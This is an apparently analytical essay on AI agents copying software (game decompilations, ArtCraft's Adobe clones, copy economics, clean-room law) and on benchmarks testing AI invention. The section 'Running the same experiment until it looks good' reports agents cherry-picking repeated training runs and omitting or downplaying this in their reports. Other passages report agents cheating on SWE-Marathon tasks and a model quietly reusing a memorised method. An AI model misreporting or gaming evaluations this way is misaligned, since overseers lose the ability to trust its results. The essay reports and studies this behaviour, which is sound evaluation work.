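TechSpot reported in October 2026 that projects for GoldenEye 007, Super Smash Bros. Melee and Halo: Combat Evolved had recently reached major milestones. A developer also used 17 agents to rebuild a playable version of a 2009 Call of Duty game. Volunteers had spent five or six years on many of the projects in the news before agents helped finish them, so AI deserves only part of the credit. A project without that groundwork made less progress. In GambiConf's *Starting a Decompilation Project from Zero*, a hobbyist describes using Claude Code to recover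 51% of Klonoa: Empire of Dreams, a 2001 Game Boy Advance game, after a year of studying the method and building tools for it.

Players already have the game, so these projects are valuable for their source code. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, explains that people use it to move games to new machines, modify them, preserve code that might otherwise disappear, and find glitches that let them finish a game faster. Quesma's *I recompiled an old game from WinXP and PowerPC binaries* describes recovering Chromatron, a puzzle game about mirrors and lasers, so that it runs on current Macs and in a web browser. The developer who recovered it had never decompiled anything before. A working copy of an abandoned program like this can help users without costing anyone much in sales.

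Faster copying also did some damage. On 15 October 2026, the administrator of decomp.dev, who uses the name Encounter, announced the closure of the site, where volunteers shared tools and tracked progress on each game. Encounter acknowledged that AI could greatly speed up the work with the right guidance and review. But some people had taken unfinished projects, completed them with AI and contributed almost nothing back. Others had rushed out barely working versions of games while volunteers were still decompiling them. VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026) also reports complaints about "bad actors" who abused the published code. However, *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that the site stopped accepting new projects and removed its public list but kept tracking existing projects on their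 own pages.

For many of these volunteers, the work was part of the reward. Encounter had designed the site to make decompilation feel like a game, in which each fraction of a percent of progress took real effort. Finishing faster benefits a person who only wants to play GoldenEye on a new machine, but a volunteer who enjoyed spending evenings decompiling it with friends may lose more than that person gains.

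### The copies of Adobe and Microsoft programs

In early October 2026, the developer Brandon Thomas released free copies of seven Adobe applications, including Photoshop, Premiere Pro and Acrobat, under the name ArtCraft. According to TechSpot's *Software is over*, Thomas was frustrated with Adobe's cancellation fees. Endicott (2026) reported in *The AI clone wars have officially reached Microsoft 365* that lookalikes of Word, Excel and PowerPoint had followed by 13 October.

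Koebler calls such copies "mostly-functional", which is fair for simple tasks. Ernie Smith, in Tedium's *What ArtCraft’s Vibe-Coded Apps Say About Adobe* (2026), found the programs fast and much smaller than Adobe's, and was editing an image within a couple of minutes. But the colour pickers were rough, and the page-layout program did not find Smith's fonts until it was updated. Popular AI's *ArtCraft review* (2026) found the drawing program capable enough for ordinary work but advised most professionals not to switch yet. The Photoshop copy's main weakness was its handling of complicated Photoshop files.

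The developer's own estimates also fell. InfoQ's *Developer behind the AI-Built Adobe Clones* (2026) reports that Thomas first projected roughly full parity with Adobe within a month, then said on Hacker News that the project was "not anywhere close to ready". According to its roadmap, the project was 45% ready for real work and needed another 2,300 to 4,100 hours of agent time. Four to six agents working around the clock could do that in a month, if the estimate is right and the work can be divided neatly among them. The earlier estimates counted how many of Photoshop's features the copy had, while the 45% reflects how well it handles professional work. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues found the same difference when they tested features separately and then together.

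ArtCraft is useful evidence because Adobe does not publish the source code of its current applications, so the model could reproduce much less from its training data than it could for SQLite. But decades of manuals and tutorials describe Photoshop's behaviour, and nobody has run hundreds of hidden tests on the copy.

The copies are most useful to people whom Adobe serves badly or not at all. ArtCraft's applications run on Linux, which Adobe's main applications don't support. Smith also suggests using the copies to open old files that would otherwise require a subscription.

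### Money moved and value created

A designer who replaces an Adobe subscription with a free copy saves money, but Adobe loses the same amount. A Linux user who had no such program benefits without taking a sale from anyone. An estimate of what a copy is worth has to count these two kinds of benefit separately.

Suppose 1,000 charities each pay $200 a year for a bookkeeping program. Another 1,500 don't buy it because it would be worth only $80 a year to each of them. Someone spends $40,000 building an equally good free copy and $40,000 a year maintaining it, and all 2,500 charities use it.

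| Who | Gain or loss in the first year |
|---|---|
| The original seller | −$200,000 |
| 1,000 existing customers | +$200,000 |
| 1,500 new users | +$120,000 |
| The maker of the copy | −$80,000 |
| Everyone together | +$40,000 |

The existing customers' savings and the seller's losses cancel out, so the value created is the new users' gain. Building and maintaining the copy costs two thirds of that amount in the first year. From the second year on, the net gain is $80,000 a year. A journalist could truthfully report that the copy was worth $320,000 to charities in its first year, which is eight times the net gain to everyone together. The example ignores the seller's running costs, some of which would end when its customers left.

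The maker bears all the costs and receives nothing, so this copy needs a volunteer, a donor or a company that sells something else. Cheap AI makes these easier to find. Clark notes that copies of gotree cost $100 to $400 each. A research group might spend that much on a copy for its own use. At that price, the group would save little by sharing the cost of building the program, but it would still have to maintain it.

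### What users lose when they switch

In the example, the copy was as good as the original in every way that mattered to the charities. In practice, a charity that switches has to move its old records, retrain its staff and find someone who can help when the accounts don't balance.

If switching takes $100 of staff time at each of the 1,000 existing customers, the first-year total falls from a gain of $40,000 to a loss of $60,000. Each charity would still have a reason to switch, because it saves $200 in fees. The second year's gain would more than make up for the loss if the maker still maintained the copy.

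Maintenance may be the hardest promise to keep. Lattner considers it an open question who will maintain all the software that AI makes easy to write, and he warns that badly managed code could grow into something nobody understands. A copy of Photoshop would also have to keep up with Adobe, which can change its file format. Customers will expect the copy to open the new files, so the 45% could fall even if the copy itself stays the same.

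Customers also need some reason to trust the code. Tom's Hardware's *Solo developer rebuilds Adobe Creative Suite in Rust using Claude* mentions safety warnings about ArtCraft. ArtCraft's code is public, so experts can inspect it, but seven large applications written in a short time are a lot to read. An established seller has a reputation to lose and usually a contract with its customers, and a copy that passes the same tests as the original doesn't come with either.

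### Who pays for the next original?

Every copy depends on someone having made the original. If copying takes away the income that would have paid for new programs, users could benefit from the copies now but have fewer new programs later.

Suppose the bookkeeping program cost $600,000 to create. The seller spent $400,000 on writing the code and $200,000 on finding out what charities needed, which included making two early versions that nobody liked. At $200,000 a year in fees, the seller needs three years to recover its money. A rival would have had to spend about $400,000 on code to compete, which gave the seller some protection.

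If AI cuts the cost of writing code by 90%, the inventor's total falls to $240,000, which takes about 14 months to recover. A copier pays only $40,000, because the finished program already shows what charities need. If a free copy takes all the customers after one year, the inventor loses $40,000 despite the cheaper code.

A copy can also do more harm than good if the lost fees would have paid for later improvements. If an improvement would have been worth $90 a year to each of the 1,000 customers after its costs, losing it would cost them $90,000 a year, more than the $80,000 in value that the copy creates.

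Some evidence suggests that developers already feel this pressure. Small game studios told 404 Media, where Koebler works, that people regularly use AI to copy their games. Mike Nolan, who studies the politics of open-source software, told Koebler that engineers say selling software by subscription is dying as a business. His remark describes how engineers felt in a month when the best-known copies were still far from ready, and evidence that Adobe was losing sales would be stronger.

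Inventors could respond by publishing less. Keeping tests private should slow copiers, since agents seem to do much better when they can see examples, as they can in MirrorCode. Withholding the source code protects a program less than it used to. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) cites OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, which tests how well agents analyse compiled programs. GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0% of the tasks at the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks came from private programs, so the models probably weren't relying on memorized source code.

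A company can also keep the program on its own servers, so that customers never receive a file to decompile. But they can still observe what the program does, and an agent can rebuild a good deal from that. Secrecy has drawbacks for the company too. Lattner points out that AI works much better on well-documented systems, but documentation that helps a developer's own agents will also help a copier's if it gets out. Users and honest contributors also lose when a project stops publishing its tests or manuals.

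Lattner is more hopeful about the reward for invention. He expects companies to compete less on owning particular code and more on how well they run their products, the communities around them, and how quickly they improve. He also argues that when building becomes much cheaper, people build new things as well as more of the old ones, as they did after compilers replaced hand-written machine instructions. A charity with an unusual need might then commission a program that was previously too expensive to write. But competing on operations and community seems likely to help established companies more than newcomers, because a small studio with one clever game has no large community to protect it.

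### Is it a clean room if the model has read the original?

Copyright generally protects the text of a program but not what the program does, so companies use clean rooms to keep the old code away from the people writing the new version. When an AI writes the new version, this separation can fail if the person directing it knows the original code or if the model was trained on it.

The AI rewrite of the chardet library raised both problems, and its low similarity score did not resolve either. The dispute was partly about a transfer of value, because a rewrite under a permissive licence lets companies use the same functions without meeting the terms on which the author shared the original code.

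The second problem also arose with Claude's C Compiler. Lattner defends learning from earlier systems, but he thinks the law is hard to apply to a machine that does it instantly and on a vast scale.

The objection about training data is weaker for ArtCraft, which Tedium describes as a clean-room project, because Adobe's code is private. Besides copyright in the code, a copy can raise questions about patents, trademarks and the design of the screen. Matching decompilation is close to the opposite of a clean room, because the hobbyist studies the original instructions line by line and succeeds only when the result is identical. Koebler says AI-made copies in general are in a copyright "grey zone", and the legal position may well differ between kinds of copy.

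Whether a copy is lawful does not determine whether it is useful, so a court ruling would not settle how well AI rebuilds software. Companies with old systems, users of abandoned programs and sellers worried about competition all have reasons to want that measured for its own sake. A benchmark for them would check whether the copy opens the customer's existing files, how fast it runs, and how much work it takes to keep up with the original's next release. It would still not test invention, because the original's designers have already decided what the software should do. ArtCraft's roadmap, for example, measures progress towards parity with Adobe.

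## Tests that ask for something nobody has built

Evaluators testing invention have no original program to compare an answer with, so they need another way to recognise a good one. They can hide an idea people have already had and see whether an AI finds it. They can also set a goal with no known limit, such as making a program run faster, or pose an open problem and check the proof. If none of these methods suits the task, people have to judge the result.

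### Rediscovering a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval test. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a better way to train language models. Human researchers had recently found one, but neither model had seen their paper.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) in January. Language models learn to write code partly by trial and error. The model writes a program and receives a score for how well it worked, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The score doesn't show what went wrong, but the computer has often printed an error message that does. SDPO uses these messages, so the model in effect teaches itself from its mistakes.

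Each agent started with a strong existing method and had 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips that train AI models, but no internet access. It had to think of an idea, write the code, run the experiments, analyse the results and decide what to try next. At $2 an hour per GPU, each agent's computing time would cost $6,000.

Epoch AI compared each agent's improvement with SDPO's. If *B* is the score of the starting method, *H* the score of the human method and *A* the score of the agent's method, the agent's share of the human gain is

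(*A* − *B*) / (*H* − *B*).

For example, if the starting method scored 60, SDPO 80 and the agent's method 63, the agent's share would be 15%.

Sol achieved 15%, or 35% on a more generous reading. But its method made training much slower, and its advantage shrank when Owen and Bye compared methods that had run for similar lengths of time. Even this improvement seems to have come from techniques that Sol had already learned. Epoch AI puts Fable 5's share at 2%, which Owen and Bye count as no improvement.

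They conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but add that recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have. One training method is narrow evidence for either statement. The standard was also unusually high, because Epoch AI chose SDPO knowing that it had worked, while many human research projects produce no improvement. The 15% therefore compares Sol with a successful team. A typical researcher might not have done much better in one attempt, but nobody tested this by giving human researchers the same starting code and computing time.

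### Running the same experiment until it looks good

Both agents' reports made their results look better than they were. When the agents stopped making progress, they repeated almost identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and kept the better ones. Both recognised in their transcripts that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). It mentioned the repeats only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its own.

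This can make a new method look convincingly better than the old one when it isn't. Suppose the two methods are equally good, and the scores of identical runs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point.

| Runs of the useless method | Average apparent gain of the best run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 5 | 1.2 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points |
| 20 | 1.9 points |

If the human method had gained five points, the best of ten runs of the useless method would appear to gain nearly a third as much. Running the old method ten times too and comparing the averages would remove this apparent gain.

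In their reports, the agents also overstated how new their methods were. They described their techniques in detail, although the techniques did little, and barely mentioned the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye are unsure how much the agents meant to deceive and how much they were confused. A judge who had read only the reports might have credited AI with two new training methods. Epoch AI avoided this mistake because its staff had the scores and transcripts and spent time checking them.

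### When the model already knows the hidden idea

The models released while Epoch AI was finishing its write-up had probably trained on the SDPO paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score in the test by rebuilding part of SDPO. It never named the method in its report, but it had searched the starting code for the word "SDPO". Owen and Bye attribute most of its score to memory.

A rediscovery test therefore goes out of date quickly. Hübotter and colleagues published in January 2026, and by October the leading models no longer had to discover anything. *ResearchGym* (2026) uses 39 smaller tasks from five papers and withholds each paper's method. It criticises earlier benchmarks for the same problem, since solutions to older tasks are probably in the training data.

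The models with knowledge of SDPO still did not match the original paper's score. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several experiments gave disappointing results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the full text of the paper, but it still scored below the original result.

This makes the original result harder to interpret, because the agents had trouble making an idea work even when somebody supplied it. If Fable 5 had thought of SDPO by itself, it might still have scored badly. InnovationEval shows that the agents did not complete the whole process of invention, but not how often they lacked a good idea. Evaluators could distinguish a lack of good ideas from a failure to develop them by having experts read the agents' notes and mark which rejected ideas deserved more work.

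### Goals that leave room to beat the record

An evaluator doesn't need to hide anything if the test asks for an improvement on the best known result. Prime Intellect has agents train a small language model of 124 million parameters to a fixed level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. The agents start from a method that takes 3,290 steps. They know that a better one exists but not how it works, and somebody has claimed a record of 2,600 steps. An agent that needed only 2,300 would have found a better method than any on the list of records.

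Beating a record means more if many people have tried to. The post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a similar contest, in which three models tried to speed up the training of an image-recognition program. The contest was chosen partly because people had worked on it without exhausting the possible speedups. That leaves an agent room to improve, but a new record might take less ingenuity than in a contest that more people have worked on.

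Two software benchmarks include goals of this kind. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) set 20 tasks that they estimate would each take a human expert 40 to 400 hours. Eight ask for a copy or extension of existing software, such as a Rust version of Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers. Five ask for copies of online products, and five are machine learning tasks. The remaining two are pure optimisation tasks. One is to match up the proteins of different species, and the other is to make a calculation run in fewer than 1,250 cycles on an imaginary processor.

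FrontierSWE focuses more on optimisation. *Harness-of-Harness* (2026) used 15 of FrontierSWE's original 17 tasks and lists nine as performance, four as implementation and two as research. These categories overlap, because only five of the 15 tasks give the agent an existing system to improve. In the other ten, the agent has to build something first. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, the September 2026 version has 34 tasks, including decoding speech from recordings of brain activity and training a weather forecasting model. An agent has up to 20 hours for each task and receives a score from 0 to 100%.

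### Why a pass mark hides an invention

SWE-Marathon scores an agent only on whether it reaches the target, so one that finished the calculation in 600 cycles would get the same mark as one that needed 1,249. A human programmer has already written a passing solution for every task. This proves that the tasks are possible, but it also means that an agent can pass without doing better than a person already has.

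Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, shows how much information this can lose. In ALE-Bench, which uses problems from programming contests, the top ten agents have different contest scores. If an evaluator asks only whether each agent beat the median human, all ten tie, although nearly half of the runs did beat that human. Hu recommends a score based on the logarithm of a ratio. A simple version for Prime Intellect's contest would be

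score = ln(*B* ÷ *A*) ÷ ln(*B* ÷ *R*),

where *B* is the number of steps at the start, *A* the agent's number and *R* the record. An agent that cut 3,290 steps to 2,925 would score 0.5, one that equalled the record of 2,600 would score 1, and one that reached 2,300 would score about 1.5. A pass mark set at the record would give these agents 0, 1 and 1. Rebuilding benchmarks can't use the same remedy for correctness, since no output can match the original more than exactly, but they could use it for speed.

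### Copying and optimising within SWE-Marathon

None of the 13 combinations of model and harness in SWE-Marathon passed more than 30% of its attempts. Desai and colleagues don't give separate pass rates for copying and optimisation, so we can't yet tell from the benchmark which is harder for agents. They classified the causes of 526 failures on ten of the tasks. On the two optimisation tasks, agents tried to cheat in 4% of the failed attempts, compared with 21% on five tasks from the copying group. An original program gives a cheating agent something to exploit, such as stored answers or tests for known behaviour. But on a machine learning task that required very fast code, agents cheated in 24% of the failures, so the difference may come from the particular tasks.

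In *SWE-Marathon-Ext*, Chauhan, Varia and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to build copies of 12 commercial products, such as the online shop system Shopify, from written specifications. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 74%, but the scores give partial credit, so they can't be compared with SWE-Marathon's pass rates. Copies of Shopify usually handled basic features, but 22 of 24 sold the last item in stock to two customers at once. The researchers contrast the features that models handled best in each product with those they handled worst, which exaggerates the typical gap.

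One SWE-Marathon task requires the agent to move a robot-control program from one machine learning framework to another, then make it run faster. In ten attempts, Claude Opus 4.7 never produced a correct copy. GPT-5.5 succeeded eight times, and its best version cut the time for each calculation from 65.88 to 6.08 milliseconds.

That is nearly 11 times as fast, but the main gain came from a standard feature that records a series of GPU operations and replays them together. The agent combined known techniques well, which is what most engineers do when they make a program faster. So a large improvement doesn't prove that the agent had a new idea. Showing that requires either examining the method or using a problem that known methods could not solve.

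### New algorithms for an old calculation

The Fourier transform was such a problem. It turns *n* measurements of a signal, such as a sound recording, into the strengths of *n* frequencies, and programs use it to compress music and process medical images. Calculating each frequency separately takes about *n*² steps, while the fast Fourier transform, which programmers have used since the 1960s, takes about *n* log *n*.

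On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that compute the Fourier transform and multiply whole numbers in very slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse*. David Harvey, a mathematician who helped find the *n* log *n* method for multiplication, wrote in a note on the new algorithm that experts had widely believed *n* log *n* was the best possible. On 24 November, OpenAI settled the question for the Fourier transform in the standard model that counts additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. According to Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (2026), the best possible method takes about *n* times the square root of log *n* operations. A computer has checked the proof.

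| Method | Formula | Size for about a million measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Each frequency separately | *n*² | 1.1 trillion |
| Fast Fourier transform | *n* log *n* | 21 million |
| OpenAI's November result | *n*√(log *n*) | 4.7 million |

The formulas leave out constant factors, which can be large. The table therefore shows how the methods compare as *n* grows, but not how long they take on a real computer. This discovery might never make a music program faster.

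It is still a discovery. No model could have memorised these algorithms, because nobody had them, and a model that could only repeat common opinion would have reported that *n* log *n* was probably the limit. The algorithms are new in history, the stricter of Boden's two meanings, and they are new at the level of algorithms, where Lattner saw nothing novel in Claude's C Compiler. These results are evidence against taking Lattner's phrase "distribution followers" to mean that language models can't produce a new idea.

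These successes are part of a wave of results from AI. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a LessWrong post by djbinder, ranks open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months. That is more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most in any one year was four.

Djbinder found no evidence that AI mostly produces counterexamples, which can sometimes be found just by searching through many cases. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

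### What a theorem has that a new product lacks

The Fourier problem was exactly specified. The new algorithm had to produce the same strengths as the old one for every possible signal, in fewer steps. In software terms, it was more like an unbuilt program than an unspecified one, but nobody knew whether such an algorithm could exist.

People had also decided long before that an answer would be worth having. Djbinder's ranking puts a problem near the top only if many mathematicians have written about it. Someone asked to write a program that helps plan a month has neither advantage, because no proof can show which planner would help.

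The contrast is weaker inside a long proof. To solve a famous problem, a mathematician usually has to invent intermediate goals that aren't in the question and decide which deserve weeks of work. An AI that does this has shown some ability to choose what to attempt. But the final proof shows whether the choices were good, while a designer who makes similar choices about a planner may not learn which were mistakes, even after people stop using it.

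These results are consistent with the argument that rebuilding scores alone can't show an ability to invent. But they should change what people expect from AI in parts of software where success can be measured exactly. A company that wants a smaller file format or a faster way to search a database could state its goal almost as precisely as a mathematician could. It is now reasonable to ask an AI for a method that nobody has thought of, instead of a copy of the best existing one.

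### Research judged by the people who did it first

Many research questions have no such measure. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for GPUs and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the two human papers were best placed to recognise a good answer, so they reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

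Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. Like InnovationEval, it uses a question that people have already answered, but the agent doesn't have to reach the same answer or improve a particular number. The agent can also safely use the internet, because the human papers weren't on it.

| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
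| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

Both reviews were clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and the directions they first proposed were close to those of the human authors. They dropped these ideas after testing them on small datasets that they had selected by hand or made up. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and made no major changes of course afterwards. They finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

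The first paper scored highest on originality, and originality tied for the second paper's highest score, so a lack of new ideas doesn't seem to have been the main problem. The agents were worse at deciding what evidence would settle a question and when an idea deserved a better test.

Kirgis and colleagues had also instructed the agents to get reviews from other AI systems. In dozens of rounds, these systems never recommended accepting a paper, and they raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings, when they needed to run different experiments. In this case, AI could recognise weak research, but the agents didn't use the criticism to produce better research.

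### Cost, disagreement and taste

Two papers are a small sample. An agent that could write an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row 25% of the time. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds less than 10% of the time, evaluators would need 29 rejections in a row. At $3,000 per paper, the model budgets alone would total $87,000, and each review takes an expert days. An automatic benchmark such as ProgramBench can score 200 tasks without human reviewers.

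There were only two papers, but their low scores make bad luck a less likely explanation. Neither was close to acceptance, and one reviewer was confident of their judgment and the other certain. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness and saw nearly all the same failures.

Reviewers can disagree even about good work. NeurIPS twice had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Using the original authors as reviewers reduces one source of error, because they know the question well. But they knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and have released the reviews and some of the agents' work so that others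 can judge.

Blind review avoids these biases, and AI has sometimes passed it. Kirgis and colleagues mention a system called Zochi, whose paper a leading language conference accepted in 2025, although people helped prepare the manuscript. They also point out that a developer can submit many papers and publicise only the successes. If each paper had a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of at least one success.

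The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 paid projects that freelancers had completed, in fields such as game development, architecture and video. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. These results are for models from 2025, so they don't show how well current ones would do. The index is also only partly a test of invention, because each client had already decided what to pay for.

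Imagining a reasonable client works well for an architectural drawing with a missing wall, but less well for a new kind of product, because people can disagree about the product without anyone being wrong. Suppose 100 people all find one planner acceptable, but none of them uses it for more than a week. Another planner annoys 90 of them, and the other ten use it every day for years. A panel vote would choose the first, although the second may be the more valuable invention. An evaluator could instead give both planners to a few hundred people and count how many still use each one after six months. This would let users apply their own taste, but by then developers might have replaced the model that wrote the planners.

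### A "growing chasm"?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and call it transformative, so they aren't dismissing the mathematical results. All three also worked on the shadow evaluations, so those evaluations support their view but aren't independent evidence for it.

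The contrast between a solved Fourier problem and two rejected papers fits this description. InnovationEval fits less well, because its agents had a score to improve, as in a verifiable task, and still did badly. The quality of the feedback may partly explain this. Checking a proof by computer gives the same result every time, and timing a robot program takes very little work, but a training run uses hours of expensive computing and returns a score that partly depends on chance. If this difference matters as much as it seems to, agents will find it hard to invent things wherever experiments are slow or noisy, even if everyone agrees on what counts as success. The results may also have come from models of different strength, so the comparison is only suggestive.

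To show that the gap is growing, we would need to measure both sides more than once. Djbinder's count does so for mathematics. For open-ended work, Claude's recent gains on *sudo L7*, the benchmark of vague requests, suggest that at least some kinds of judgement are improving quickly too. The two trends can't be compared directly because solved problems and well-handled requests have no common unit.

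Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Each round will need new unpublished papers. If the scores rise, they will have to work out whether the agents have become better researchers or the new questions were easier.
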